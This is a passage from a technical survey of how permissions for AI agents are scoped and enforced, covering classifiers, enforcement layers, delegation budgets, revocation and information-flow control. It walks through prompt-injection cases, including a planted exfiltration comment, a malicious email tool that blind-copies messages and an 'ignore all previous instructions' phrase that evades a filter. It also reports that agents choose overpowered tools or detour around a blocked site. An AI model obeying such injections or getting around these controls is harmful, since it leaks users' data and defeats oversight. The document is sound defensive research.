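A company may not need a policy for every tool call if it can withhold the credentials that a task doesn't require. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) tested this idea on 600 invented tasks from six departments of a fictional company. A language model trained on 500 of the tasks read each task description and predicted which of 15 permissions the task needed. With 355 million parameters, the model was small enough for a company to run on its own machines. The agent received only the permissions that the model predicted and the department's role allowed.

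Noyan gave each permission a weight of 1, 2 or 3 according to its risk, for a total of 31, and measured how much of that total each method removed in the other 100 tasks:

| Method | Average risk removed per task | Share of 31 |
|---|---|---|
| The department's role alone | 8.65 | 27.9% |
| The role and the task classifier | 26.15 | 84.4% |

The comparison shows how much unused authority a role leaves with an agent. But the score rises with every permission removed, including those the task needs, so a system that granted nothing would score 100 per cent. With the more cautious version of the classifier that Noyan used for the table, 23 per cent of tasks lost at least one permission they needed. At a slightly looser setting, the classifier on its own withheld a needed permission from 21 per cent of tasks and granted at least one unneeded permission to 23 per cent.

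Before the tests, Noyan set two conditions for practical use. Fewer than 10 per cent of tasks could lose a necessary permission, and precision had to be at least 0.90. No version of the classifier met both. Anthropic's much larger Claude Haiku 4.5 withheld necessary permissions from fewer tasks, 11 per cent, but gave unnecessary permissions to 42 per cent.

All 600 descriptions were of legitimate work. Noyan expects the classifier to grant too much if an attacker can influence the description, but has not yet measured how often this would happen. Some permissions were also too coarse for any classifier to get right. For instance, permission to read databases covered both harmless and confidential records, and accounted for 34 per cent of the excess risk that the classifier granted.

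### Choosing a plan that fits the grant

Tool lists, derived policies and classifiers are all attempts to determine what a task requires. Zhou and Zhang point out that the requirements depend on how the agent decides to do the task. Suppose a user wants a report based on approved records. The agent could analyse the records on the company's own computer, or retrieve a larger dataset and send it to an outside analysis service. Every permission in the second plan may be necessary for that plan, even though the first would produce an equally good report and disclose less.

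They express the choice as follows:

π ∈ Π*q*(*g*) such that *A*(π) ⊆ *G*

Here *g* is the goal, *q* is the quality the user requires and Π*q*(*g*) is the set of plans that reach the goal at that quality. *A*(π) is the authority that plan π needs, and *G* is what the current grant allows. Suppose the grant for the report is:

*G* = {read approved records, run local analysis, email Alice}

The two plans need:

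- *A*(π₁) = {read approved records, run local analysis, email Alice}
- *A*(π₂) = {read full dataset, upload to analysis service, email Alice}

Only π₁ fits within *G*, so the agent should choose it. If no plan fits, the agent can ask for a specific addition to the grant, offer a less ambitious result or ask the user to clarify the request. This order also improves approval requests, because a person sees one only after the agent has looked for a plan that doesn't need approval.

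The agent may need to inspect some data before it knows which plans are possible. Zhou and Zhang suggest granting limited access for exploration, then deciding separately whether to allow any more. Some plans are also hard to rank. One might read sensitive files locally while another sends less sensitive data to an outside company, and the better choice depends on the organisation's priorities.

Current agents often choose plans that use more authority than the task requires. Parkinson and colleagues cite a test of 11 agents in 544 scenarios where a less powerful tool would have been enough. Six of the agents picked a more powerful tool in over 30 per cent of cases.

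### Elastic least privilege

One reason for such choices may be that agents rarely see how much authority each option involves. Parkinson and colleagues propose a scheme called elastic least privilege, which puts a price on that authority. An agent always holds a small baseline of permissions and can borrow others for a limited time, within an outer limit set by its owner. It pays for them from a budget that refills gradually. The agent sees the price of each option before it chooses, and it can return a permission early to spend less. When a loan expires or the budget runs out, separate software takes the borrowed permissions back, whether or not the agent cooperates.

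The price per minute is:

cost = *s* × (*h*₁*w*₁ + *h*₂*w*₂ + … + *h*ₙ*w*ₙ)

Each *w* is the power of one borrowed permission, for example 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. Each *h* starts at 1 and is higher if the agent has made other requests recently. The multiplier *s* reflects how close the agent is to a dangerous combination of three things: exposure to untrusted text, access to sensitive data and a way to send data out or change something. It is 1.5 when one is present and 3 when two are. The system refuses any request that would complete the combination, even if the request is within the agent's limit. Once present, each of the three counts until the session ends, because the data may still be in the model's context after the agent gives up the permission.

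Parkinson and colleagues illustrate this with a programming agent that has to repair a public software project. The agent has already read public comments, which count as untrusted text, so *s* is 1.5:

1. The agent borrows permission to read the code, at 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 units a minute. It studies the fault for six minutes, which costs 9 units.
2. It borrows permission to change the code. Two of the three dangerous things are now present, so the basic price for both permissions is 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units a minute. The earlier request raises this to 14.
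3. It finishes the repair in six minutes, at a cost of 84 units, and returns both permissions. The total is 93 units.

If the agent had borrowed both permissions for 20 minutes at the start, it would have spent 20 × 12 = 240 units and could have changed the code for more than three times as long.

In a second example, a planted comment tells the agent to collect the user's private code and publish it. The agent borrows access to one private project after another, each using more of its budget than the last, until the budget runs out after eight. The budget limits how much private code the agent can read, but the fixed prohibition on completing the dangerous combination stops it from publishing anything.

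Both examples come from a simulation whose parameters were chosen to show how the scheme works, and nobody has tested the scheme with a real agent. A language model might ignore the prices, or it might save money by leaving the task unfinished. An attacker could block legitimate work by making the agent waste its budget. High prices could also reveal which data is sensitive. The prohibition would stop some ordinary jobs, such as moving private code into a public project, unless the owner made an exception.

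### Whether to trust a policy that a model wrote

A policy and the software that enforces it both belong to the trusted computing base, the set of components that must work correctly for a system to be secure. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that this base becomes uncertain when a model writes the policy. Engineers can check ordinary security software against a precise specification, but no such specification exists for turning a user's request into rules. If the model writes the wrong rules, the software will still enforce them. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) makes a similar criticism of Conseca, whose guarantees depend on the assumption that the policy generator is safe.

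Tiffany and colleagues reply that writing a policy is a safer job for a model than carrying out the task. The policy writer answers one well-defined question and normally sees no text from outsiders, while the agent may work through dozens of steps and read whatever it finds. This protects against most prompt injection but not against ordinary mistakes. Sapien sometimes wrote a looser policy than it could have, which let through roughly one in 20 of all the Toolathlon attacks. That figure includes only errors that the chosen attacks could exploit. A model working alone also made frequent mistakes in the AutoCedar tests.

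*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls for a translator that can show that the request and the policy agree on every decision. This remains an open problem. A request such as "don't share anything sensitive" has no exact meaning until somebody defines "sensitive", and any automatic comparison between English and formal rules can be wrong.

A more practical safeguard is to let the model's policy tighten but not loosen the limits that people have written, much as Zhu and Wang's certificates can only narrow what an agent's credentials allow. In Shi and colleagues' Progent, an organisation can write permanent prohibitions that no generated policy can override. The model's mistakes then reduce the extra protection but leave the original limits in place.

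This helps more when those limits are tight. The invoice agent's limits can come from the reviewed template, so a poor generated policy does little damage. A personal assistant's limits have to allow send_money because its user may someday want a refund. When the user asks only for an inbox summary, the generated policy may therefore be all that prevents a theft. Tiffany and colleagues suggest a separate step that asks the user to confirm actions such as large transfers, even when the generated policy allows them.

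## Enforcing one policy at the tool, application, operating system and network

Sapien checks tool calls, so its protection depends on the agent having no other way to act, but many agents have several. Suppose a user approves an agent's summary of a meeting and tells the agent to send it only to Alice, who works at a partner company. The agent could use an email tool, run a command that contacts the mail service directly, or type the message into a webmail page. Different software handles the message in each case, but the user's limit has to hold in all of them.

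### Six places to check one email

If the agent uses the email tool, the harness passes the tool call to an MCP server. That server sends a request to the mail service's application programming interface (API), the set of operations the service offers to other programs. The operating system opens the connection, and the network carries the encrypted request. With webmail, a browser takes the place of the MCP server. A company could check the message at any of these points:

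| Enforcement point | Available information | What it can block | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | The tool's name and arguments, and the task grant | A call addressed to Bob, or one with a different text | What the tool does after the call, and actions that bypass the tool |
| Container around the tool server | The files and network addresses the server tries to use | Reading private files or contacting an unapproved server | An extra recipient in a request to the approved mail service |
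| Mail service's API | The sending account, every recipient and the full message | Delivery to anyone except Alice, if the service has the rule | The user's task, unless the request or credential includes it |
| Browser | The web request behind each click | Sending, when the task only allows reading | Actions outside the browser, and data in formats it cannot interpret |
| Operating system | Which program opens which files and connections | Any program except the email tool contacting the mail service | The recipient and text, which the program has usually encrypted already |
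| Network | Addresses, ports and the amount of data | Connections to any other server | The difference between an email to Alice and one to Bob |

The harness has the best information about the task, but an agent that runs its own commands can go around it. The operating system handles every connection the agent's programs make but has little information about what each one means. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a specification for controlling agents' actions, notes that the kernel, the core of the operating system, can observe calls such as connect() and write() but not the user's request or the session's context. It therefore recommends kernel checks as a backstop and does not allow vendors to claim compliance based on them alone.

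The semantic gap makes it hard to choose a single level for a rule. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that rules about clicks and keystrokes are brittle, while rules written at too high a level may not specify anything concrete to enforce.

### A credential that loses the recipient

A rule's limits can also be lost between two components that both work correctly. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user permits an agent to send summary *S* to Alice, and the written policy records both the text and the recipient. The system then issues the agent a credential marked only "may send mail". If the agent sends a message to Bob, the mail service verifies the credential and delivers the message, because it never received the limits on text and recipient.

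Zhou and Zhang express what should have happened as a condition:

α(*E*(*M*(*P*))) ⊆ ⟦*P*⟧

- *P* is the approved policy, and ⟦*P*⟧ is the set of effects it permits.
- *M*(*P*) is the set of credentials and enforcement rules that implement the policy.
- *E*(*M*(*P*)) is everything those controls allow in practice.
- α translates those effects into the policy's terms. For example, it turns a web request with a particular email address into "send to Alice".

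In words, the controls must not allow anything that the policy forbids. In the mail example, the two sides are:

- ⟦*P*⟧ = {send *S* to Alice}
- α(*E*(*M*(*P*))) = {send *S* to Alice, send *S* to Bob, send the payroll file to Alice, …}

The second set is larger than the first, so the condition fails. The company can fix this by giving the mail service the missing limits or by enforcing them before a request reaches the service. A system that blocked all email would satisfy the condition, so satisfying it does not show that a system is useful.

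The company also has to count every route to the mail service. On any one route, a message must pass all the checks, so the allowed effects are an intersection. The agent can choose among the routes, so the total is a union:

*E* = (checks on route 1) ∪ (checks on route 2) ∪ …

| Route | Check on the way | Credential | Allowed messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email tool | The harness permits only *S* to Alice | Any email | *S* to Alice |
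| Command line | None | Any email | Any email |

Together, the two routes allow any email, so the harness's strict check achieves nothing against an agent that can run commands with the same credential. A recipient limit in the mail service would cover both routes. Otherwise, the company could use the operating system to block the command-line route. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* allows a reference monitor to consist of several enforcement points, such as tool gateways and proxies for outgoing traffic, provided that they jointly check every security-relevant action and the agent cannot bypass them.

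Software can check the condition automatically in some cases. According to Zhou and Zhang, the policy and the descriptions of each tool's effects must be in a language that supports this kind of analysis, such as Datalog. The translation α must include every possible effect. If it is unclear whether an address belongs to Alice, for instance, α must include the possibility that the message may go to someone else. The system must also block any route that the description doesn't cover.

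### Confining tool servers with AgentBound

An MCP server that runs on the user's machine normally has all the user's privileges, so an email tool could also read private files. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) runs each server in a container that starts with no privileges. A manifest lists the general capabilities the server needs, such as network access, and the user approves the details, such as one web address or one folder. The email tool might get a connection to the mail service and the key for using it, but no access to files.

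Bühler and colleagues used language models to write manifests from the source code of 296 popular servers. According to these manifests, 83.1 per cent of the servers need to connect to the network and 74.1 per cent need to read files. The team sent 96 of the manifests to the servers' developers, about three-quarters of whom did not reply. The paper's 80.9 per cent accuracy figure comes from the 21 who gave a verdict, of whom 17 accepted the manifest. Two of the researchers also wrote manifests by hand for 48 servers, and the generated versions matched theirs on 787 of 816 capabilities, or 96.5 per cent. In 23 of the 29 disagreements, the model had left out a capability, which would stop a tool from working but would not expose anything.

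In tests with malicious servers, the container stopped a maps tool that secretly replaced Google's address with an attacker's. It did not stop a clock tool whose description told the agent to redirect cryptocurrency transfers, because the transfers used another tool's permitted connection. An email to Bob through the approved mail service would get past the container in the same way.

The container added an average of 0.3 to 0.6 milliseconds to each operation and about 90 to 430 milliseconds to server startup. Both delays are small compared with the time a language model takes to respond.

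AgentBound enforces its network rules as device-to-device rules. When a server starts, the container looks up the IP addresses of the approved sites and blocks all other addresses. If the mail service moves to a new address, the tool may stop working until the server restarts. If another site shares an approved address, the tool may be able to reach that site too.

### Permissions on application data in AC4A

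*AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) attaches permissions to data instead of tools, so one permission can cover several routes to the same data. An application arranges its data in a tree. A calendar, for example, might have years, then months, then days. Each permission combines part of the tree with an action, such as reading June 2026.

When the agent calls the application's API, a function written by the application's developer works out which permissions the call needs. AC4A subtracts the permissions the user has granted and allows the call only if nothing is left. Suppose the agent may read June and asks for June and July:

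{read June, read July} − {read June} = {read July}

If a call lacks the required permission, AC4A refuses it and can show the user which permission is missing. The same permission applies when the agent uses a browser. A configuration file links parts of the web page to the data they display. Before the agent receives the page, AC4A covers the parts the agent may not use.

Sharma and Grossman demonstrated this with Outlook Calendar, the travel site Expedia and a payment wallet. An agent with permission to read June could not read July or add an event, whether it used the API or the web page. It could book flight DL 1847 only after the user granted permission for that flight. These were case studies, and the paper does not report how much AC4A slows an agent down or what share of attacks it stops.

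For the email, the tree could contain recipients, and the user could grant "send" for Alice alone. The protection would then depend on the function that reads the request. If it read the "To" field but not the blind copies, AC4A would allow a hidden copy to Bob, because AC4A cannot independently check the function. Web pages carry a similar risk because the agent can see any part that the configuration file leaves out. Sharma and Grossman wrote a working file for Outlook without Microsoft's help, but they warn that such files can break when a site changes its pages. They consider maintaining these files the framework's biggest practical limitation.

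AC4A cannot yet express a condition such as requiring a purchase to be under $200. Permissions also last until someone removes them, so an agent allowed to email Alice once could keep emailing her.

### Browser requests in ceLLMate

A browser agent works through clicks and keystrokes, which are hard to write rules about because a click at the same point on the screen might open an email on one page and delete it on another. Forbidding the agent to enter a site's address doesn't work either. When Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025) tried this in *ceLLMate*, the agent reached the forbidden site through a search engine.

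Their system checks the web requests that clicks produce. A website's developers publish an "agent sitemap", a list that gives each type of request a meaningful name. On GitLab, a site for managing software projects, one name covers requests to add an SSH key, which would give someone a new way into the account. Policies refer to these names, so a rule against adding keys works no matter which buttons the agent clicks. A rule can also test values, such as an order's total, and count requests. Without a count, an agent with a $50 limit could make two purchases of $49.

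Meng and colleagues built a sitemap by hand for 51 GitLab operations and set two ordinary tasks, commenting on an issue and upvoting one. To simulate an agent fully controlled by an attacker, they scripted 12 attacks, such as deleting a project or creating an access token, and ceLLMate blocked them all. Every attack needed an action that the policy forbade, so the test did not cover misuse of a permitted action, such as posting a secret in a comment.

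In a test of 11 page visits, the delay grew with the size of the sitemap:

| Sitemap | Total time | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.93 s | – |
| 100 entries | 14.94 s | 7.25% |
| 200 entries | 15.35 s | 10.10% |
| 300 entries | 16.02 s | 15.0% |

The browser extension also used about 25 megabytes of memory.

A language model chooses from the site's ready-made policies for each task, and the user confirms the choice. Three models from 2025 picked exactly the right set of policies in 94 to 100 per cent of tasks, depending on the model and the kind of website. They were less reliable when they also had to fill in a limit such as a maximum price, with 81 to 97 per cent correct on shopping sites.

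For webmail, ceLLMate could let an agent email only Alice, provided her address appears in readable form in the request. It does not cover WebSockets, connections that stay open for live updates and often use a site's own data format. It also adds no protection for actions that a sitemap leaves out. Websites have to publish and maintain these sitemaps, work that Meng and colleagues compare to writing API documentation.

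### The operating system and network as a backstop

A browser extension cannot control commands that the agent runs elsewhere on the machine. The attack on Claude Code showed that even an allowed command can have an unplanned network effect. *ActPlane* (2026) argues for checks in the operating system, since every program needs it to open a file or connection. Agents declare policies in a small rule language, and the kernel enforces them using eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small programs inside the kernel. After a refusal, the agent receives an explanation instead of an error code. In tests, ActPlane improved compliance, including on routes that checks on tool calls could not observe, and added 1.9 to 8.4 per cent overhead. As with other policies that a model writes, the organisation would still need limits that the agent cannot loosen.

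*AgentKernel* (2026) connects the two levels differently. Before a tool starts, software outside the kernel uses the agent's identity, the source of its input and the tool's declared needs to produce a list of permitted system calls (requests from a program to the kernel). It then installs the list in the kernel. The list also applies to any programs the tool starts, so a malicious tool cannot escape the list by launching another program.

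For the email to Alice, such a list could allow only the email tool to connect to the mail service, which would prevent the agent from using the command line to send email through that service. The harness or the mail service would still have to enforce the limit on recipients.

Network rules can block the same route for a whole machine, but they are less precise when several programs share an address. To read recipients, the company would have to decrypt the traffic at a proxy. The proxy would then hold much the same information as the browser, along with employees' passwords and private messages, and some programs refuse connections that a proxy decrypts. Meng and colleagues add that controls outside the browser are usually coarse and may affect unrelated traffic.

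### A common policy for several layers

If each team writes its own version of the rule about Alice, the versions may drift apart. Microsoft's Agent Control Specification moves the rule into a file that different agent frameworks can share. The file specifies which policy to run at each of eight points in an agent's work:

| Stage | Points where a policy can run |
|---|---|
| Session | When the agent starts and when it shuts down |
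| User | When a request arrives and before the final answer goes out |
| Model | Before and after each call to the model |
| Tools | Before and after each tool call |

At each point, the harness supplies the current context, and the policy returns one of four verdicts: allow, warn, deny or escalate. In Microsoft's example, an agent must not email anyone outside the company. A Python program and a JavaScript program load the same policy file and refuse the same message, so a company can change frameworks without rewriting its rules. All eight points are inside the agent's own software, so the specification does not by itself stop a command that contacts the mail service directly.

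Tigera's *Multi-Layer Policy for Securing AI Agents* extends one policy down to the operating system. Tigera sells software for running agents securely, and its proposal includes no measurements. Administrators write all their rules in Cedar. A gateway applies the rules about who may use which tool, and a translator turns the rules about files and connections into eBPF programs for the kernel.

Tigera writes that "the policy you wrote is the policy that gets enforced everywhere", but acknowledges that the kernel can use only some of the rules. The gateway would have to enforce a rule such as "only to Alice", because the kernel has no information about recipients. That rule also needs a companion rule that only the email tool may contact the mail service. A shared language makes it easier to review the two rules together, but somebody would still have to recognize that the second is needed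 and write it.

### Google's refund agent

Google's demonstration of a customer-service agent shows how several layers handle one attack. In Saboo and Dong (2026), *Build zero-trust AI agents with Google's Agent Development Kit*, a customer with a $149 order tells the agent to ignore its instructions and refund $10,000. The customer also asks it to run a script that prints the host machine's environment variables, which often contain secret keys. The agent has three protections outside the model:

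| Protection | What it stops | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| A signature on every database write | Someone altering a refund in the database later without detection | A false refund that the agent signs itself |
| A sandbox with no network access for scripts | A script reading the host's secrets or sending data out | A false refund through the normal database connection |
| A gateway with fixed checks on prompts, answers and database updates | Known attack phrases, secret keys and refunds that fail the amount check | Anything the checks do not describe |

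The published code also includes a check that does not fully enforce its rule. The gateway looks for the phrase "ignore previous instructions", but the customer's message contains "Ignore all previous instructions", so the filter does not match it. A later check would still stop the $10,000 refund, because it blocks any order update that does not contain the text "149.00".

That check would allow a refund of $9,149.00, which contains the same text. It would also block a correct refund on an order with a different price. A real system would read the refund as a number and compare it with the order's total. The code is only a demonstration, but it breaks the preservation condition in the same way as the mail credential, because it tests for a piece of text when the policy limits the amount.

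### Outside services with coarse permissions

If another firm runs the mail service and offers no permission narrower than "may send mail", the company can put a broker in front of it. The broker keeps the credential away from the agent, as the custodian in SUDP does, and forwards only messages with the approved recipient and text. This also stops the agent from using the command line to get around those limits.

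The broker must interpret every field that can add a recipient and keep up with changes to the service. It also becomes an attractive target because it may hold credentials for many agents. For rare or sensitive messages, the company could let the agent save a draft and have a person send it.

### Names and tools that change

Components may also resolve "Alice" to different recipients. The user says "Alice", but the directory lists two people with that name, and the mail service delivers to an address that someone may have turned into a mailing list. Zhou and Zhang describe a research system, ZTAC, that handles a similar problem with files and other objects. It finds the object a name refers to before deciding whether to allow an operation, then checks that the operation reaches that object. An email broker could similarly record Alice's directory entry and address when the user approves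 the message, and refuse to send it if either has changed. It could also use a fingerprint of the summary to detect changes to its text.

A tool's behavior can change while its name stays the same. Postmark, an email delivery company, warned its customers about a fake "postmark-mcp" tool that someone had published under its name. The publisher built trust over 15 versions, then made version 1.0.16 blind-copy each email to the attacker. The security company Koi points out that the agent could not detect the extra recipient, because each call appeared to succeed.

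With this tool, a harness could correctly check that the call names only Alice, but the email would still reach the attacker. A container that permits the mail service's address would not stop the blind copy if the tool sends it through that service. A broker or mail service that restricts recipients could refuse the message, because it receives the complete request, including the blind copy.

A company can also keep using a tool version it has reviewed until someone checks the new one, but this doesn't work for a remote tool whose owner can change it at any time. Zhou and Zhang propose effect contracts, which describe the data a tool may access, whom it may send the data to and what it may change. A check based on a contract may miss unauthorised behaviour if the contract leaves out a possible effect, and may block legitimate work if it lists effects the tool cannot produce. They suggest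 comparing each contract with code changes and observed network traffic, so that a new recipient triggers a review even when the tool's name and arguments have not changed.

### When the shared decision service fails

A single decision point for all layers keeps their decisions consistent, but a fault in it can affect every agent at once. Google Cloud had this kind of failure on 12 June 2025, in a service that checks policies for requests to its APIs. According to Google's report, quoted in Willison (2025), a policy change with blank fields spread worldwide within seconds and made the service crash repeatedly. Google had released the code one region at a time, but this did not expose the fault because the faulty part ran only when such a policy arrived.

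In a report that Ventrata reproduced on its status page, Google promises to make the service "fail open", so that requests still go through when a check fails. Microsoft's specification includes rules for failing closed, which means refusing an action when the policy cannot produce a verdict. Failing open is reasonable for a check on usage quotas, where a mistake may only let through some extra traffic. The check on the summary's recipient should fail closed, because a late email is better than one sent to the wrong person.

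Each enforcement point could also keep a signed copy of the last valid policy and use it for a limited time. Work would continue through a short outage, but a cancelled permission might stay in force until the copy expired. The company can reduce the risk of an outage by rejecting policies with blank fields and trying each change on a few agents first. If the recipient check failed open, an attacker could disable it by overloading the decision service.

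## Keeping limits in force while the agent works

A saved copy of a policy or an unexpired token can keep a cancelled permission in force. Zhou and Zhang give three ways a valid token can outlast the authority behind it: another agent has used up the task's limit, an earlier attempt at the same action has already succeeded, or someone has withdrawn the grant. The host's posture may also have changed since the token was issued. Sapien's rules about the order of calls can stop one agent from paying twice within a task, but several agents may share a single limit.

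### Two agents and one laptop

Suppose an employee asks an agent to buy one laptop. The agent has two sub-agents search different shops and gives each a token that allows it to buy one laptop. Each sub-agent stays within its own limit, but together they can buy two.

*A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) proposes that budgets should narrow when an agent delegates work, and that sub-agents should inherit approval requirements. On its own, a rule that no sub-agent may have a higher limit than its parent would accept both tokens here, because each has a limit of one. The company also needs a limit on the total.

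A shared record of purchases does not help if both sub-agents read it before either one buys:

| Step | Sub-agent A | Sub-agent B | Laptops bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Finds no purchase in the record | – | 0 |
| 2 | – | Finds no purchase in the record | 0 |
| 3 | Buys a laptop | – | 1 |
| 4 | – | Buys a laptop | 2 |

Zhou and Zhang's solution is to reserve part of the limit before each purchase. The shared record accepts a reservation only if:

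bought + reserved + requested ≤ limit

When A asks, the sum is 0 + 0 + 1 = 1, so A gets the reservation. B's request then brings the sum to 0 + 1 + 1 = 2, so the system refuses it. The system must test the condition and record the reservation in one indivisible step, for example by locking the database entry. If these were two steps, both requests could pass the test before either reservation was recorded. The purchasing tools must also reject any order without a reservation.

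### A purchase with no reply

Suppose A places the order but receives no reply. The order may never have reached the shop, the shop may have rejected it, or the shop may have accepted it but the confirmation was lost. If A orders again, the employee may end up with two laptops.

As with a repeated invoice payment, the usual remedy is to give every attempt the same identifier, called an idempotency key, which lets shops that support such keys detect duplicates. Zhou and Zhang point out that agents complicate this because they may respond to a timeout with a new plan. The agent might choose a different laptop, split the order or switch tools, so the new request no longer matches the old one. The harness can reduce this problem by attaching the key to the purchase the employee requested instead of to a single tool call. But if the agent switches shops, the new shop has no record of the key,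 and only the reservation can prevent a second purchase.

The reservation therefore has to remain until the outcome is known:

| Event | Bought | Reserved | Left to buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reserves the laptop | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A's order times out | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Outcome 1: the shop confirms that it rejected the order | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Outcome 2: the shop confirms that it accepted the order | 1 | 0 | 0 |

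B may buy a laptop only after outcome 1.

Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, acknowledge a related weakness in their system for controlling agents. Its log counts an action only if the tool reports success. If a shop accepts an order but its reply gets lost, the log contains no purchase, and a rule that allows one purchase would permit another. They say such a rule is reliable only if the tools use idempotency keys or the company later checks what happened.

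### What revocation can undo

If the employee cancels the request while the order is still unanswered, A can no longer retry, but the shop may already have accepted the original order. What revocation achieves depends on how far the work has gone:

| Stage | What revocation prevents | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has not started | The action, once every enforcement point has the update | Nothing |
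| The agent has read a file | Further reads | Copies, summaries and stored answers |
| The agent has sent an order but has no reply | A retry | An order that the shop may still fulfil unless it agrees to cancel |
| The shop has delivered the laptop | Further purchases | A laptop to return |
| Someone has received an email from the agent | Further emails | The information that the recipient now has |

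Delegation adds another difficulty, because a sub-agent may continue after its parent has stopped. Zhou and Zhang describe two research systems that address this. MiniScope invalidates session tokens that depend on a withdrawn authorisation. VERA follows the chains of delegation and lets a shared agent keep its access as long as at least one independent chain remains valid. If two managers have authorised the same agent, for instance, it can continue working for one after the other withdraws. To stop the agent completely, a security team would have to revoke both chains.

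It is safest to remove an agent's means of sending sensitive data before the agent receives the data, because nobody can undo a disclosure.

### The Trust Ratchet

The Trust Ratchet, part of the design that Silverlock published for Cloudflare in August 2026, allows an agent's permissions to shrink during a task but never grow.

Silverlock's example is the agent that compares a payment processor's report with two ledgers every night. At the start, the agent has five permissions:

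*C*₀ = {fetch processor report, read ledger 1, read ledger 2, open support case, post summary}

The task then proceeds as follows:

1. The agent requests the processor's report. The policy classifies the report as protected, so the harness holds it back from the model.
2. The system switches the task from its "Baseline" state to a "Restricted" state, which removes the permissions to contact the processor and open a support case.
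3. The harness stops any work that relies on the old permissions, and the network closes the affected connections. Every enforcement point deletes its saved decisions and confirms that it is using the new state.
4. Once all the confirmations have arrived, the harness gives the report to the model.
5. The agent reads the ledgers. A memo in one of them contains a planted instruction to attach the full account history to a support case.
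6. The agent tries to open the case, and the harness refuses. If the agent tries to connect to the same destination directly, the network blocks it too.
7. The agent submits its results, and the system posts a summary to the finance team's channel.

From step 4 onwards, the agent has only three permissions:

*C*₁ = {read ledger 1, read ledger 2, post summary}

The summary can contain only the reconciliation status and numerical totals, with no free text. The model cannot choose another channel or attach a file.

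Step 3 must come before step 4, because if the harness released the report while one enforcement point was still using the old permissions, a sub-agent working in parallel could send the data out through that point. If a confirmation is missing, the harness keeps holding the report. A task can also start in the restricted state, and Silverlock requires this when nobody has classified the task's initial data.

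### The price of a one-way restriction

The agent has to wait for the slowest enforcement point to confirm, so one faulty component can stop the task. If the system can classify a response only by its contents, the harness must also hold the entire response until the check finishes. Someone has to decide in advance which data is sensitive and which permissions each type of data removes. If these categories are too broad, the ratchet blocks ordinary work. For example, an agent that finds a discrepancy cannot ask the processor about it without a new task.

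The ratchet cannot prevent a leak through an approved destination that an attacker has taken over, an output format that allows too much information, or a connection that bypasses the enforcement points. It also does little to keep results accurate. A planted memo could cause the agent to report a false total that still fits the approved format.

Silverlock describes an architecture but reports no measurements, so the delay it would add, the share of attacks it would stop and the amount of useful work it would block are all unknown.

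### Tracking individual pieces of data

The ratchet restricts a whole task after one sensitive response. Data-flow tracking is more precise because it attaches restrictions to individual values. CaMeL, a research system from 2025, separates planning from data processing. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes this as isolating control flow (the sequence of steps) from the data that passes through those steps. CaMeL's interpreter tracks which values depend on which others and checks the policy at each tool call.

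Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, present a related system from Microsoft called Fides. It gives each value two labels, one for who may read it and one for whether its source is trusted. When the agent combines values, the result has the strictest combination of their labels. If Alice, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, the readers of a combined summary are:

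{Alice, Bob, Carol} ∩ {Bob, Carol, Dan} = {Bob, Carol}

The summary is untrusted if either document is untrusted. An agent that reads a single untrusted email would therefore lose the ability to take many actions, since everything it wrote afterwards would count as untrusted. Fides avoids this by hiding the email from the model that plans the task. Suppose a user asks for a summary of three emails and wants it sent to a colleague:

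1. The planning model requests the emails. Fides stores their text and gives the model only a name for it, such as "emails_0".
2. The planning model asks a separate model, which has no tools, to summarise "emails_0". Fides stores the summary under another name.
3. The planning model calls the messaging tool with the colleague's address and the name of the summary. Fides inserts the text just before sending.

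An instruction planted in an email could spoil the summary but could not change the recipient, because the address came from the user. If the next step depends on the emails, the separate model can answer a narrow question, such as whether any of them contains a meeting request. A yes-or-no answer leaves little room for a planted instruction, though it can still be wrong.

In the reconciliation example, labels could let the agent ask the processor about a transaction in the processor's own report while still preventing it from sending ledger data. This would require hiding the ledger data from the model that writes the question.

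Costa and colleagues tested Fides with GPT-4o on AgentDojo. Without policy checks, 152 planted attacks succeeded against a basic agent. With the checks, no attacks succeeded against either the basic agent or Fides, after the researchers excluded cases that they judged the benchmark had wrongly counted. The checks made ordinary tasks harder to complete:

| Agent | Office tasks | Travel | Banking | Slack |
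|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, without checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Basic, with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Fides, with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Fides recovered some of the lost work in three of the four areas but did worse in travel, where GPT-4o had trouble using the stored names. OpenAI's o1, then a stronger model, reached 68 per cent there. Many banking tasks failed because the user asked the agent to follow instructions in a file, which the policy treated as untrusted.

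The security result also depended on accurate labels. Costa and colleagues marked a type of data as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it, but a company would not know in advance which types of data attacks would use. Fides also does not stop indirect leaks. Someone who can observe which tools an agent uses may be able to infer something about the data it read.

*SPA* (2026) found a similar drop in performance for an agent that plans before it acts. Data-flow checks reduced its success on AgentDojo tasks from 53.0 to 29.0 per cent. The planning design had already stopped nearly all attacks, so the checks only reduced the rate of successful attacks from 0.4 per cent to zero.

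### Ways to continue after a refusal

Kravchenko and colleagues designed APPA to help agents keep working when a label blocks them. An agent can start a temporary copy of itself to read an untrusted web page. The copy may return only values in a fixed format, such as a ticket number and a severity level. The system then discards the copy's context. The page could still cause the copy to report the wrong severity, but the page's text never reaches the main agent. When APPA refuses an action, it also lists permitted ways to proceed.

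On 20 simulated corporate tasks with three 2026 models, APPA completed 87 to 91 per cent of runs, depending on the model and prompt, and no attacks succeeded. When the researchers removed the suggested ways to proceed, which help the agent recover, completion with one model fell to 35.0 per cent, still with no successful attacks.

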